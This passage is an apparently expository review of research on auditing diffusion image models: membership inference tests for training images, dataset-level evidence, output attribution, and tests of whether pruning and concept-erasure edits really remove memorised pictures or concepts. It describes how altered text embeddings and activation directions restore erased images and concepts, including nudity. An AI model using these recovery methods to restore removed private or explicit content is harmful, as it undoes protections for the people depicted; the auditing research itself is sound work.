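Influence is the square of how much the picture changes when a number is raised slightly. If raising one number by 0.01 changes the picture by 0.05, and raising another by 0.01 changes it by 0.01, the first has 25 times the influence. The auditor ranks the numbers for each image, drops the 40% with the least influence, and computes the usual score from the rest. The auditor needs the image decoder and the noise predictions, but not the denoising network's hidden activations.

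Rao and colleagues trained three latent diffusion models and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three other datasets. The table gives the results for SimA.

| Training data | AUROC, whole latent | AUROC, 40% dropped | Members caught at 1% false positives, whole latent | Members caught, 40% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.847 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 17.0% |
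| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon (fine-tuned) | 0.935 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| COCO (fine-tuned) | 0.937 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 49.4% |
| Flickr (fine-tuned) | 0.700 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Dropping the less influential numbers also improved the basic test, PIA and a fourth test, SecMI, on all six datasets. Dropping 40% at random usually made SimA slightly worse, so the gain comes from ranking the numbers by influence. On ImageNet, the most influential 10% of the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.660, while the least influential 10% gave 0.547.

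The largest gain, on the Pokémon test, is also the least certain because the test had only 417 non-members. A false positive rate of 1% corresponds to about four images, so small changes in their scores can move the threshold a lot. For every test, the researchers also reported the best result over a range of timesteps. An auditor without labelled images could not choose the timestep in the same way.

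The models had also seen their training images many times. Rao and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for 2,048 passes through its data, and the fine-tuned models saw each image at least 20 times on average. The gains therefore show how to improve a test that already works, but not whether the test would work on a large model that has seen most images once or a few times.

### Non-members from a different source

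A membership test can get a high score without detecting membership. Suppose all the members are web pictures collected before 2022 and all the non-members are phone photographs from 2025. A classifier could separate them by their subjects or image quality without running the diffusion model.

Liang and You found that published tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew members and non-members from different datasets. The members came from LAION, the model's training data, and the non-members came from COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. An image classifier with no access to the diffusion model identified 90% of the members, with a false positive rate of 12%. It outperformed every membership test they tried on those images.

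They then replaced the COCO photographs with LAION images that the model had not trained on, following *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024). The AUROC fell from 0.699 to 0.523 for SecMI and from 0.762 to 0.535 for PIA. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members that each test identified fell from about 30% to 1.3%.

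The gradient test did better than these, but it was still unreliable. Liang and You set its threshold on one group of images and tested it on another. For Kohaku-XL, a model trained on comic-style pictures, the test caught 57% of members and wrongly flagged 42% of non-members. Its overall accuracy was 57%, and a classifier that saw only the images was almost as accurate, at 56%. That classifier should have been right only half the time, because the members and non-members were meant to be random samples from one collection. The two groups probably differed slightly, even in this careful comparison.

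On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gradient test was 72% accurate at one threshold and 57% accurate at a supposedly stricter one, compared with 53% for the image classifier. But the stricter threshold produced both fewer detections and more false alarms. Changing the threshold alone cannot cause both, so it is unclear how much of the gradient test's advantage is real.

Dubiński and colleagues got similarly poor results in *CDI*. They tested eight models, taking non-members from the matching validation or test sets. At a false positive rate of 1%, four earlier tests caught on average between 1.0% and 2.2% of members. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is a member, a flag from the best of these tests raises that chance to only about 69%, whereas a flag from the improved SimA test on the model fine-tuned on COCO would raise it to 98%. Testing single images is therefore more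 promising for small, heavily trained fine-tuned models than for the large models they come from.

### Pooling evidence over a collection

A photographer or picture agency usually wants to know about a whole collection, and weak evidence from many images can be combined into strong evidence. In the earlier example, the gap between members and non-members was a twentieth of the standard deviation, far too small to classify one image. With about 4,300 images in each group, the same gap would be 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, giving a p-value of about 0.01.

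*CDI* tests whether an owner's published pictures were in the training data. The owner supplies those pictures along with unpublished pictures of the same kind. An independent examiner computes several membership scores for each picture and trains a simple classifier on some of the pictures to combine the scores. The examiner then applies the classifier to the remaining pictures and uses a statistical test to check whether the published ones score higher on average than the unpublished ones, by more than chance would explain.

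For two models trained on COCO's 80,000 images, Dubiński and colleagues needed 70 suspect pictures for one and 200 for the other to reach a p-value below 0.01. For five models trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, they needed between 1,000 and 6,000. For some models, the method worked even when 80% of the suspect pictures were not in the training data.

The method works better with access to the model's internals but does not require it. One of the new scores uses gradients to find the 20% of the latent that most affects the error, replaces it with noise, and measures how well the model restores it. Without the scores that require internal access, the examiner needs about a third more pictures on average, a modest increase if the developer will provide noise predictions but not weights.

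To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the test on 10,000 pictures that were not in the training data. The average p-value was about 0.4, far from significant. But a court would need to know how often the p-value in individual trials fell below 0.01, which the average does not show.

The unpublished pictures are the method's main weakness. An artist's unpublished work may consist of sketches and rejected drafts, which could be harder or easier for a model to denoise than finished paintings. The test could then show a significant difference even if the developer had used none of the artist's work. Liang and You identified this problem, which is harder to detect in a real dispute because nobody can check whether the test's result is correct.

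In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for unpublished pictures by using a different type of image generator to make a variation of each suspect picture. They treat the variations as non-members, and pass the suspect pictures through that generator's image compressor so that both groups have similar artefacts. The method then estimates what share of the suspect pictures the developer used. This matters in the United States because a fair-use analysis considers how much of a work someone has taken.

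On one model, the average error of the estimated share was 0.058, so the method might estimate a true share of 50% as 44% or 56%. But that model is not a diffusion model, and neither are three of the other four the researchers tested. They also left out the case where the true share is zero, so their results do not show how often the method would lead to a false accusation against a developer.

### Outputs that do not depend on any single source

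Even if an image was in the training data, a particular output may not depend on it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by removing one source at a time (a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist) and generating the picture again from the same noise.

Retraining a model for every source would take too much computation, so the researchers built ensembles of diffusion models and averaged the predictions within each ensemble. They train each model on a different selection of sources. For example, four models form six possible pairs, so six sources can each be assigned to a different pair. To remove a source, the researchers drop the two models trained on it. Every other source still has at least one model trained on it, so only the chosen source is removed completely.

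Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest change that removing any one source could cause shrank as the training set grew, both in the pixels and in the content of the picture. This held whether the source was an image, a person or an artist. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the training image closest to one output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left that output largely unchanged.

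The effect may decline because a single source makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a dataset of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so the share removed stayed the same. The effect still declined. It also declined in 1,282 ordinary models they trained from scratch. But those models used only 256 or 1,024 images of digits, so the evidence for larger training sets comes from ensembles. Commercial models can train on about a billion images, well beyond the range of either experiment.

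These results do not show that a developer never used a picture, because every source in the experiments was in the training data, including those whose removal changed almost nothing. Dai and Gifford suggest that developers could use such results to dispute having had access to a work, which is part of proving copyright infringement. But a small change after removal shows only that the model could have made much the same picture without the work. A membership test is designed to check whether the developer used it.

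Liang and You note that a positive membership test does not prove copying, because proof requires an output substantially similar to the original and the test does not provide one. Dai and Gifford's results describe typical cases, so they do not rule out such outputs. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even very large models occasionally produce near copies. They also removed only one source at a time, so an output could still depend on a larger group, such as all the painters in one movement.

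Dai and Gifford see the decline as a natural form of privacy for leaked private pictures, since a generated face usually does not depend on any one person in a large training set. That protects people from appearing in the outputs, but someone who already has the photograph and can query the model with it could still determine whether it was in the training data.

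## Testing whether removed images and concepts are still in the model

If a model copies a private photograph or draws something it shouldn't, developers can edit its weights until the known prompts no longer produce it. Output tests that no longer produce the image can't show whether the edit removed the information the model needs to make it or only stopped those prompts from producing it.

Suppose one part of a model turns the word "cat" into an internal signal of 1, and a second part multiplies that signal by 5 to draw a cat. The cat disappears whether an edit makes the first part send 0 or makes the second part multiply by 0, so an auditor can't distinguish the two edits by typing "cat". But an auditor with access to the weights can send a signal of 1 straight into the second part. A cat then appears only if the edit left the second part unchanged.

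This test works only if the intervention doesn't supply the answer. Adding 5 after the second part would produce a cat in both cases, even if the model had lost everything it had learned about cats. The auditor therefore needs a control to measure how much of the result came from the model.

The difference between removing an image or concept and only blocking prompts from producing it matters most for models with public weights. If users of a hosted service can only type prompts, blocking may be enough. But someone who downloads the model can change its text embeddings and activations directly.

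### Neurons that trigger a memorised image

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy particular training images. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which turn the text vectors into the information that image positions receive. They left out the second half of the U-Net because blocking its value layers barely affected copying.

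Their method, NeMo, first needs a quick measure of copying. It runs one denoising step from each of several random seeds and subtracts the starting noise from the predicted noise. With a memorised prompt, the results are unusually similar across seeds. NeMo then looks for neurons that react abnormally to the prompt, using the score

$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's average activation size for the memorised prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. If a neuron normally averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an activation of 0.5 gives a score of 6.

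NeMo turns off every neuron that scores above 5 or below −5. If the copying continues, it lowers the threshold by 0.25 at a time until the similarity across seeds falls to an ordinary level. It also turns off the most active neurons in each layer, since a neuron that varies a lot on ordinary prompts can matter without having a high score. Finally, it turns the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and leaves off only those that would restart the copying.

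In many cases this left only a few neurons, or even just one. Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that a single neuron could hardly store a whole picture. They describe these neurons as triggering the copying, which other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, then carry out. Their experiment therefore showed how to stop a known prompt from producing a copy, but not whether the model could still make the copy some other way.

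### Altered text embeddings bring the images back

Two years later, several of the same researchers tested this in *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026). They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo and with Wanda, a pruning method first developed for language models. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it acts on. It then removes the 1% of weights in certain layers that matter most for the memorised prompt compared with an empty one.

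The researchers searched for text embeddings that would make the edited model reproduce the image, instead of trying more prompts. An embedding is made up of continuous values, so the search can reach points that don't correspond to any words. The search requires a copy of the image, which an auditor checking a removal request would normally have.

They generated ten pictures for each image and counted the image as reproducible if any of the ten had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7. The table gives the share of reproducible images.

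| Model and edit | Original prompts | Altered embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 0.98 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, unedited | 1.00 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 after NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 after Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The Wanda edit would have received a perfect score on both models in an output test with the original prompts, yet more than half of the images could still be reproduced.

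The images could in principle have come from the search rather than the model. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 59,136 numbers, over three times as many as the latent, so a long enough search could encode a whole image in it. To check this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on images the model had not memorised. Almost none became reproducible (they give the share as 0.00 in one place and 0.02 in another). Reproducing an arbitrary image took a search at least ten times as long.

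The embeddings supplied some information, because the search raised the average similarity for images that were not memorised from 0.17 to 0.48. This makes the Wanda results less certain than the NeMo ones. After Wanda, the average similarity for memorised images was 0.76 on version 1.4 and 0.70 on version 2.0, so the share counted as reproducible depends heavily on the cut-off. After NeMo, it was 0.91 on version 1.4, about the same as before the edit. A single search step made 73% of the images reproducible again, which suggests that a small change to the prompt embeddings was enough to undo NeMo's effect on them.

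The researchers also tried pruning more heavily. When they repeated NeMo on the new embeddings, other embeddings still produced the images. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda eliminated the images, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to generate anything else.

The conclusion also depends on the test. UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack that searches for adversarial prompts, failed to bring the images back after pruning. An auditor who used only that attack would have concluded that both edits had worked.

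### Three arguments that memorisation is not local

Pruning assumes that a memorised image depends on a small set of weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues make three arguments against this assumption, based mainly on 100 different embeddings that all reproduce the same image.

First, the triggers are not close together. The researchers ran the search from 100 random starting points, and every search succeeded. The resulting embeddings were even further apart than the starting points. Blocking the area around the original caption therefore leaves many other ways to reach the image.

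The second argument is that if an image had a fixed place in the network, its triggers should produce similar activations, but the activations for the 100 triggers differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that lead to different memorised images. This is weak evidence in the layers that NeMo reads. A value layer multiplies the text embedding by fixed weights, so embeddings that are far apart will usually give different activations there, even if they lead to the same image. The researchers found similar differences in the rest of the U-Net, which is more informative, but they measured them at the first denoising step, and the activations could still converge later.

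The third argument is that pruning methods choose different weights for different triggers of the same image. The overlap between two triggers is the number of weights chosen for both divided by the number chosen for either. For Wanda, it was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 elsewhere, but the high figures are partly an artefact, because a layer where NeMo chose no weights counts as perfect agreement. The overlap was no higher for triggers of the same image than for prompts that lead to different images.

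These results show that NeMo and Wanda do not find a consistent place where the image is stored. Both methods choose weights by how strongly they respond to a particular input, so they are likely to find the path from that input to the image. The results would be much the same if the image were stored in one compact place that many inputs could reach. Zhang and colleagues' theory of memorisation allows for this, since a single hidden unit can hold a duplicated image. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite that work to explain why triggers are so common. An embedding doesn't have to be exact, on their account, if it steers the model into the memorised state.

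### Attention heads that control the usual route

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. A cross-attention layer consists of several heads, which each compute their own attention map and pass on their own information. The researchers scored each head by how much the prompt changes its map:

$$S=1-\cos(A_{\text{cond}},A_{\text{uncond}})$$

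Here $A_{\text{cond}}$ is the head's attention map with the prompt and $A_{\text{uncond}}$ is its map without it. A head scores 0 if the two maps are the same. For memorised prompts, a few heads in the first layers scored far higher than the rest, while for ordinary prompts the scores were more even.

To test whether these heads cause copying, Lian and colleagues weakened three heads at a time in each of the first four layers. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads greatly reduced the similarity to the training image. Weakening the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect, and weakening three random heads had an intermediate effect.

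Turning off a whole head also removes useful information, so they developed a milder method. Let $h_c$ be the head's output with the prompt, $h_u$ its output without one, and $r=h_c-h_u$ the difference. The method removes the part of $h_c$ that lies along $r$:

$$h'=h_c-\lambda\,\frac{h_c\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

If $h_c$ is (3, 1) and $h_u$ is (1, 1), then $r$ is (2, 0). At full strength ($\lambda=1$), the result is (0, 1), which keeps the part of the output that the prompt did not affect. This method reduced copying as much as turning the heads off did, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better.

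The table shows the results of applying the method to different groups of the 16 cross-attention layers. Lower SSCD scores mean less copying, and higher CLIP scores mean a better match to the prompt.

| Layers changed | SSCD, version 1.4 | CLIP, version 1.4 | SSCD, version 2.0 | CLIP, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
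| Next four | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Last twelve | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| All 16 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

In version 1.4, changing the first four layers reduced copying more than changing the other twelve together, and weakened the images' match with the prompt much less. In version 2.0, the effect is less concentrated in those four layers, and the next four also matter.

The selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that NeMo identifies, or 77% in the first four layers alone. Each layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads, so three heads chosen at random from each layer would contain about 38% of the neurons. The two methods therefore agree much more than expected by chance, although they select their targets differently.

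There is little evidence so far from newer models. Of the 500 prompts researchers usually use, only 32 made Stable Diffusion 3 produce an image with a similarity above 0.30. On those 32, the method reduced the average similarity from 0.34 to 0.22.

### How both findings can be true

Lian and colleagues tested the usual memorised prompts, while Kowalczuk and colleagues tested other ways of producing the same images. Both sets of results make sense if the heads connect the usual prompt to the image and the image itself is stored elsewhere. Weakening the heads would then stop the prompt from producing the image without removing the image from the model.

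Lian and colleagues' explanation is compatible with this. They suggest that the first cross-attention layers are a bottleneck where the text sets the subject and layout, and that later layers mostly refine the result. Hintersdorf and colleagues' description of their neurons as triggers also fits. On this reading, the title of Lian and colleagues' paper overstates their findings, because their experiments locate what starts the copying, not where the image is stored.

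A direct test would be to weaken the heads and then search for altered embeddings that bring the images back. If the images returned, the heads would be part of only one of many ways the model can produce them. Lian and colleagues' method selects heads separately for each prompt, so a fair test would let it select again for each new embedding. Even if the method blocked every embedding, it would not protect a model with public weights, because it acts during generation and anyone running the model could switch it off.

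Kowalczuk and colleagues did find a way to remove most of the images. They fine-tuned the whole model so that embeddings which had triggered a copy instead produced pictures with similar content and style but different details. They also trained it on ordinary images to preserve its other abilities. Afterwards, the same kind of search could reproduce only 2% of the images on version 1.4 and 6% on version 2.0, and image quality on version 1.4 did not suffer. But the fine-tuning trained the model against this kind of search, so another kind might recover more.

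The researchers could not get the same result with a LoRA, which they take as further evidence that removal requires changes throughout the model. Changing all the weights was enough to remove the images, but that does not prove it was necessary. Someone who knew where an image was stored might be able to remove it with a smaller edit.

### What concept erasure changes

Concept erasure has a broader goal than removing a memorised image. Erasing the concept of a car should stop the model from drawing any car, while removing one copyrighted photograph of a car should leave it able to draw others. Methods designed to erase concepts do poorly at removing single images. After Kowalczuk and colleagues applied two of them, ESD and Concept Ablation, altered embeddings could still reproduce 98% and 97% of the memorised images, respectively.

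Most erasure methods for Stable Diffusion change only a small part of the model. Of the six that Shi and colleagues examined, UCE and MACE changed only the cross-attention weights that compute keys and values, and SPEED changed only those that compute values. ESD-x and SDErasure also changed only cross-attention, while ESD-u changed only parts of the U-Net outside cross-attention.

A UCE edit that erases cats leaves every layer outside cross-attention unchanged, including those that turn activations into fur and ears. An auditor who has the original model can confirm this by subtracting the weights. Given the same activations, the unchanged layers would compute the same results. It is still unclear how easily someone can get the edited model to produce activations that lead to a cat.

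Shi and colleagues review several ways to test whether removed images and concepts are still in a model. Some tests search for new text embeddings or adversarial prompts. Others supply visual context, guide generation with a classifier or fine-tune the edited model on a few examples. These tests give the model different amounts of help. For example, fine-tuning on pictures of cats may teach the model about cats again, so a cat in the output doesn't prove that the edit had left the concept in place.

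### How SAE-Audit tries to restore a concept

Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, changes activations while keeping the weights and prompts the same. It needs both the original model and the edited one.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with a dog. Keep the cases where the original model draws the cat from the first prompt but not the second, and the edited model draws no cat from the first.
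2. Choose the three places in the U-Net where the original model's activations respond most to the concept. The researchers ran each audit twice, with two different ranking rules.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder at each place, using only the original model's activations, and use it to read both models.
4. Select the ten features at each place whose response to the concept weakened most after the edit, and combine them into a direction.
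5. Add this direction to the edited model's activations while it generates new scenes, and check whether the concept returns. Repeat with random features as a control.

To select features, the method multiplies two measures:

$$V=\frac{|\mu_N|}{\sigma_N}\left(1-\frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\right)$$

Here $\mu_N$ is the average difference in a feature's strength between the two prompts in the original model, $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_E$ is the average difference in the edited model. The method limits the ratio $\mu_E/\mu_N$ to between 0 and 1. If a feature is 0.8 stronger for cats in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.2 stronger in the edited model, it scores 2 × 0.75, or 1.5. If the edit leaves the difference at 0.8, the feature scores 0.

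The direction uses the original model's differences for the selected features, multiplied by a strength chosen on a separate set of scenes. It is the same for every prompt, image position and denoising step. The random control puts the same values on other, randomly chosen features. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the selected features restore it at least 20 percentage points more often than the random ones and a statistical test favours them.

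### Objects return more often than styles

The researchers tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, for a total of 78 combinations. In 21% of the cases they generated in the first step, the original model drew the concept correctly and the edited model still drew it. They excluded 11 combinations that left too few usable cases. Seven of these involved SPEED, which had not properly erased the concept. An ordinary output test is enough to detect such failures.

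The table shows some of the 67 remaining combinations. Each number is the share of test images in which an automatic detector found the concept.

| Concept | Erasure method | Original model | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | UCE | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Cat | ESD-u | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle | SDErasure | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Nudity | MACE | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
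| Seurat's style | ESD-x | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Pikachu | UCE | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Monet's style | All six | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The result for cats after UCE is the clearest, because the random features never produced a cat. The bicycle result of 0.81 is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from only 16 test images, and the selected features restored the bicycle in 13 of them, compared with 7 for the random features. The edited model's images had already averaged 0.40 on the bicycle detector, not far below the 0.6 cut-off, so almost any disturbance could push some of them over it.

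Shi and colleagues recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 combinations: 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content. The total somewhat overstates the method's success because it takes the better of two audits for each combination. Separately, the two ranking rules recovered 22 and 37 combinations. The researchers call these results exploratory, partly because they had seen some of the test results before making later choices about the method.

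A new test on cats after UCE, with the direction fixed in advance, gave a smaller effect. The selected features produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 images and the random ones in none. This gain of 15 percentage points would not have counted as a recovery under the original rule. However, the test did not first exclude scenes where the original model did not draw a clear cat, and the original model drew one in only 21 of 48.

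The detector can also overstate or understate how much of a removed concept has returned. Three people reviewed a sample of cat images and recognised a cat in 12 of 20 made with the selected features and 2 of 20 made with random ones. They judged that 10 of the 20 selected-feature images also showed the rest of the requested scene correctly. For bicycles, images made using one of the ranking rules were full of repeated bicycle frames and almost always lacked the person requested in the prompt.

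The Seurat result looks even less like a real recovery, because the direction mainly restored the dots. When the researchers gave the detector "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the success rate after ESD-x fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the rate for the original model's images fell only from 0.88 to 0.75.

### Whether the concept was found or supplied

A restored cat does not prove that the edited model had kept its own representation of cats, because the auditor added a direction that came from the original model. Shi and colleagues tested how much the direction itself contributes by applying an earlier version of it to prompts for dogs, in a model from which ESD-x had erased cats. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 with random features and 2 of 40 with no intervention. Only half of the images still showed a dog.

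The direction produces cats even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, so it does more than repair the model's response to the word "cat". In the example at the start, this is more like sending a signal into the second part than reconnecting the first.

The edited model must still supply the cat's shape and pose. The same general push towards "cat" is applied at every position, so it doesn't specify where the head or tail should be, yet half of the images in the sample showed a recognisable cat in the right scene. The random controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of similar size would produce this result.

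The strength of the push makes the result harder to interpret. Every recovered combination needed a push of at least 8 times the average difference that the features show in the original model, and many needed 32 times. The push is less extreme than these multiples suggest, because the average includes many positions where the cat does not appear. In one set of audits, only 0.4% of activation values left their normal range with the push, compared with 0.2% without it.

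The controls for altered embeddings and for SAE-Audit test different things. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on images that the model had never memorised, which shows roughly how much the search can supply on its own. An equivalent control for SAE-Audit would add the cat direction to a model that had never learned about cats, but a separately trained model would arrange its activations differently, so the direction would probably have no meaning there. The control with random features shows that the particular direction matters, but not how much of the cat comes from the direction rather than from the model.

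Shi and colleagues rightly conclude only that an edited model can stop producing a concept and still respond to directions taken from the original model. They leave open how much information about the concept remains. Their finding still matters to a company releasing a model, because anyone with the original weights can compute such a direction and add it to the edited model.

The feature selection is also weaker evidence about erasure than it seems. In the audits with the first ranking rule, features whose response had weakened restored the concept 22% of the time on average, compared with 4% for features whose response had survived, which suggests that the weakened features are the ones that matter. But in the new test on cats after UCE, features chosen with another method, SAeUron, from the original model alone restored the cat in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 for features chosen by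 the amount of weakening. An auditor who only wants to know whether a concept can return may not need to know what the edit weakened.

### What a failed recovery covers

A different direction restored the Monet style in 88% of the test images after ESD-u, so the zeros for Monet don't mean that all six methods had removed the style completely. Shi and colleagues calculated this direction as the average difference between the activations for Monet prompts and for matched prompts without the style, and added it without using a sparse autoencoder. The resulting images tended to have Monet's brushwork but not his composition.

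Changing where the direction is applied can affect the result just as much. After ESD-u, the bicycle returned in 3% of images when the places were chosen with one ranking rule and in all of them with the other, so an auditor who used only the first rule would have reported that the bicycle was gone.

Attacks that use more information about the concept also recovered more. Concept Inversion, which learns a new text token from 25 reference images, restored concepts in 66% of test images on average, compared with 21% for SAE-Audit with the first ranking rule. After ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style, Concept Inversion restored it in every image, while SAE-Audit restored it in at most 12%. But Concept Inversion could not restore Monet's style, which a simple direction recovered.

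In the only test on a newer model, which was small, Shi and colleagues used another method to erase the English springer, a dog breed, from FLUX.1-schnell. The selected features produced a detectable springer in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 for random features and 6 with no intervention. The difference is too small to show whether the approach works on transformers.

An auditor can also restore some removed concepts without reading activations or having the original model. One comparison in the study used the edited model unchanged, generating each test image with 24 different sampler settings and keeping the best result. This restored the concept in 39% of cases on average, about the same as SAE-Audit's 40% with its better ranking rule and a single attempt. The two tests succeeded on different edits. Changing the sampler settings restored cats every time after ESD-x but in only 8% of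 cases after UCE, where SAE-Audit restored them in 76%.
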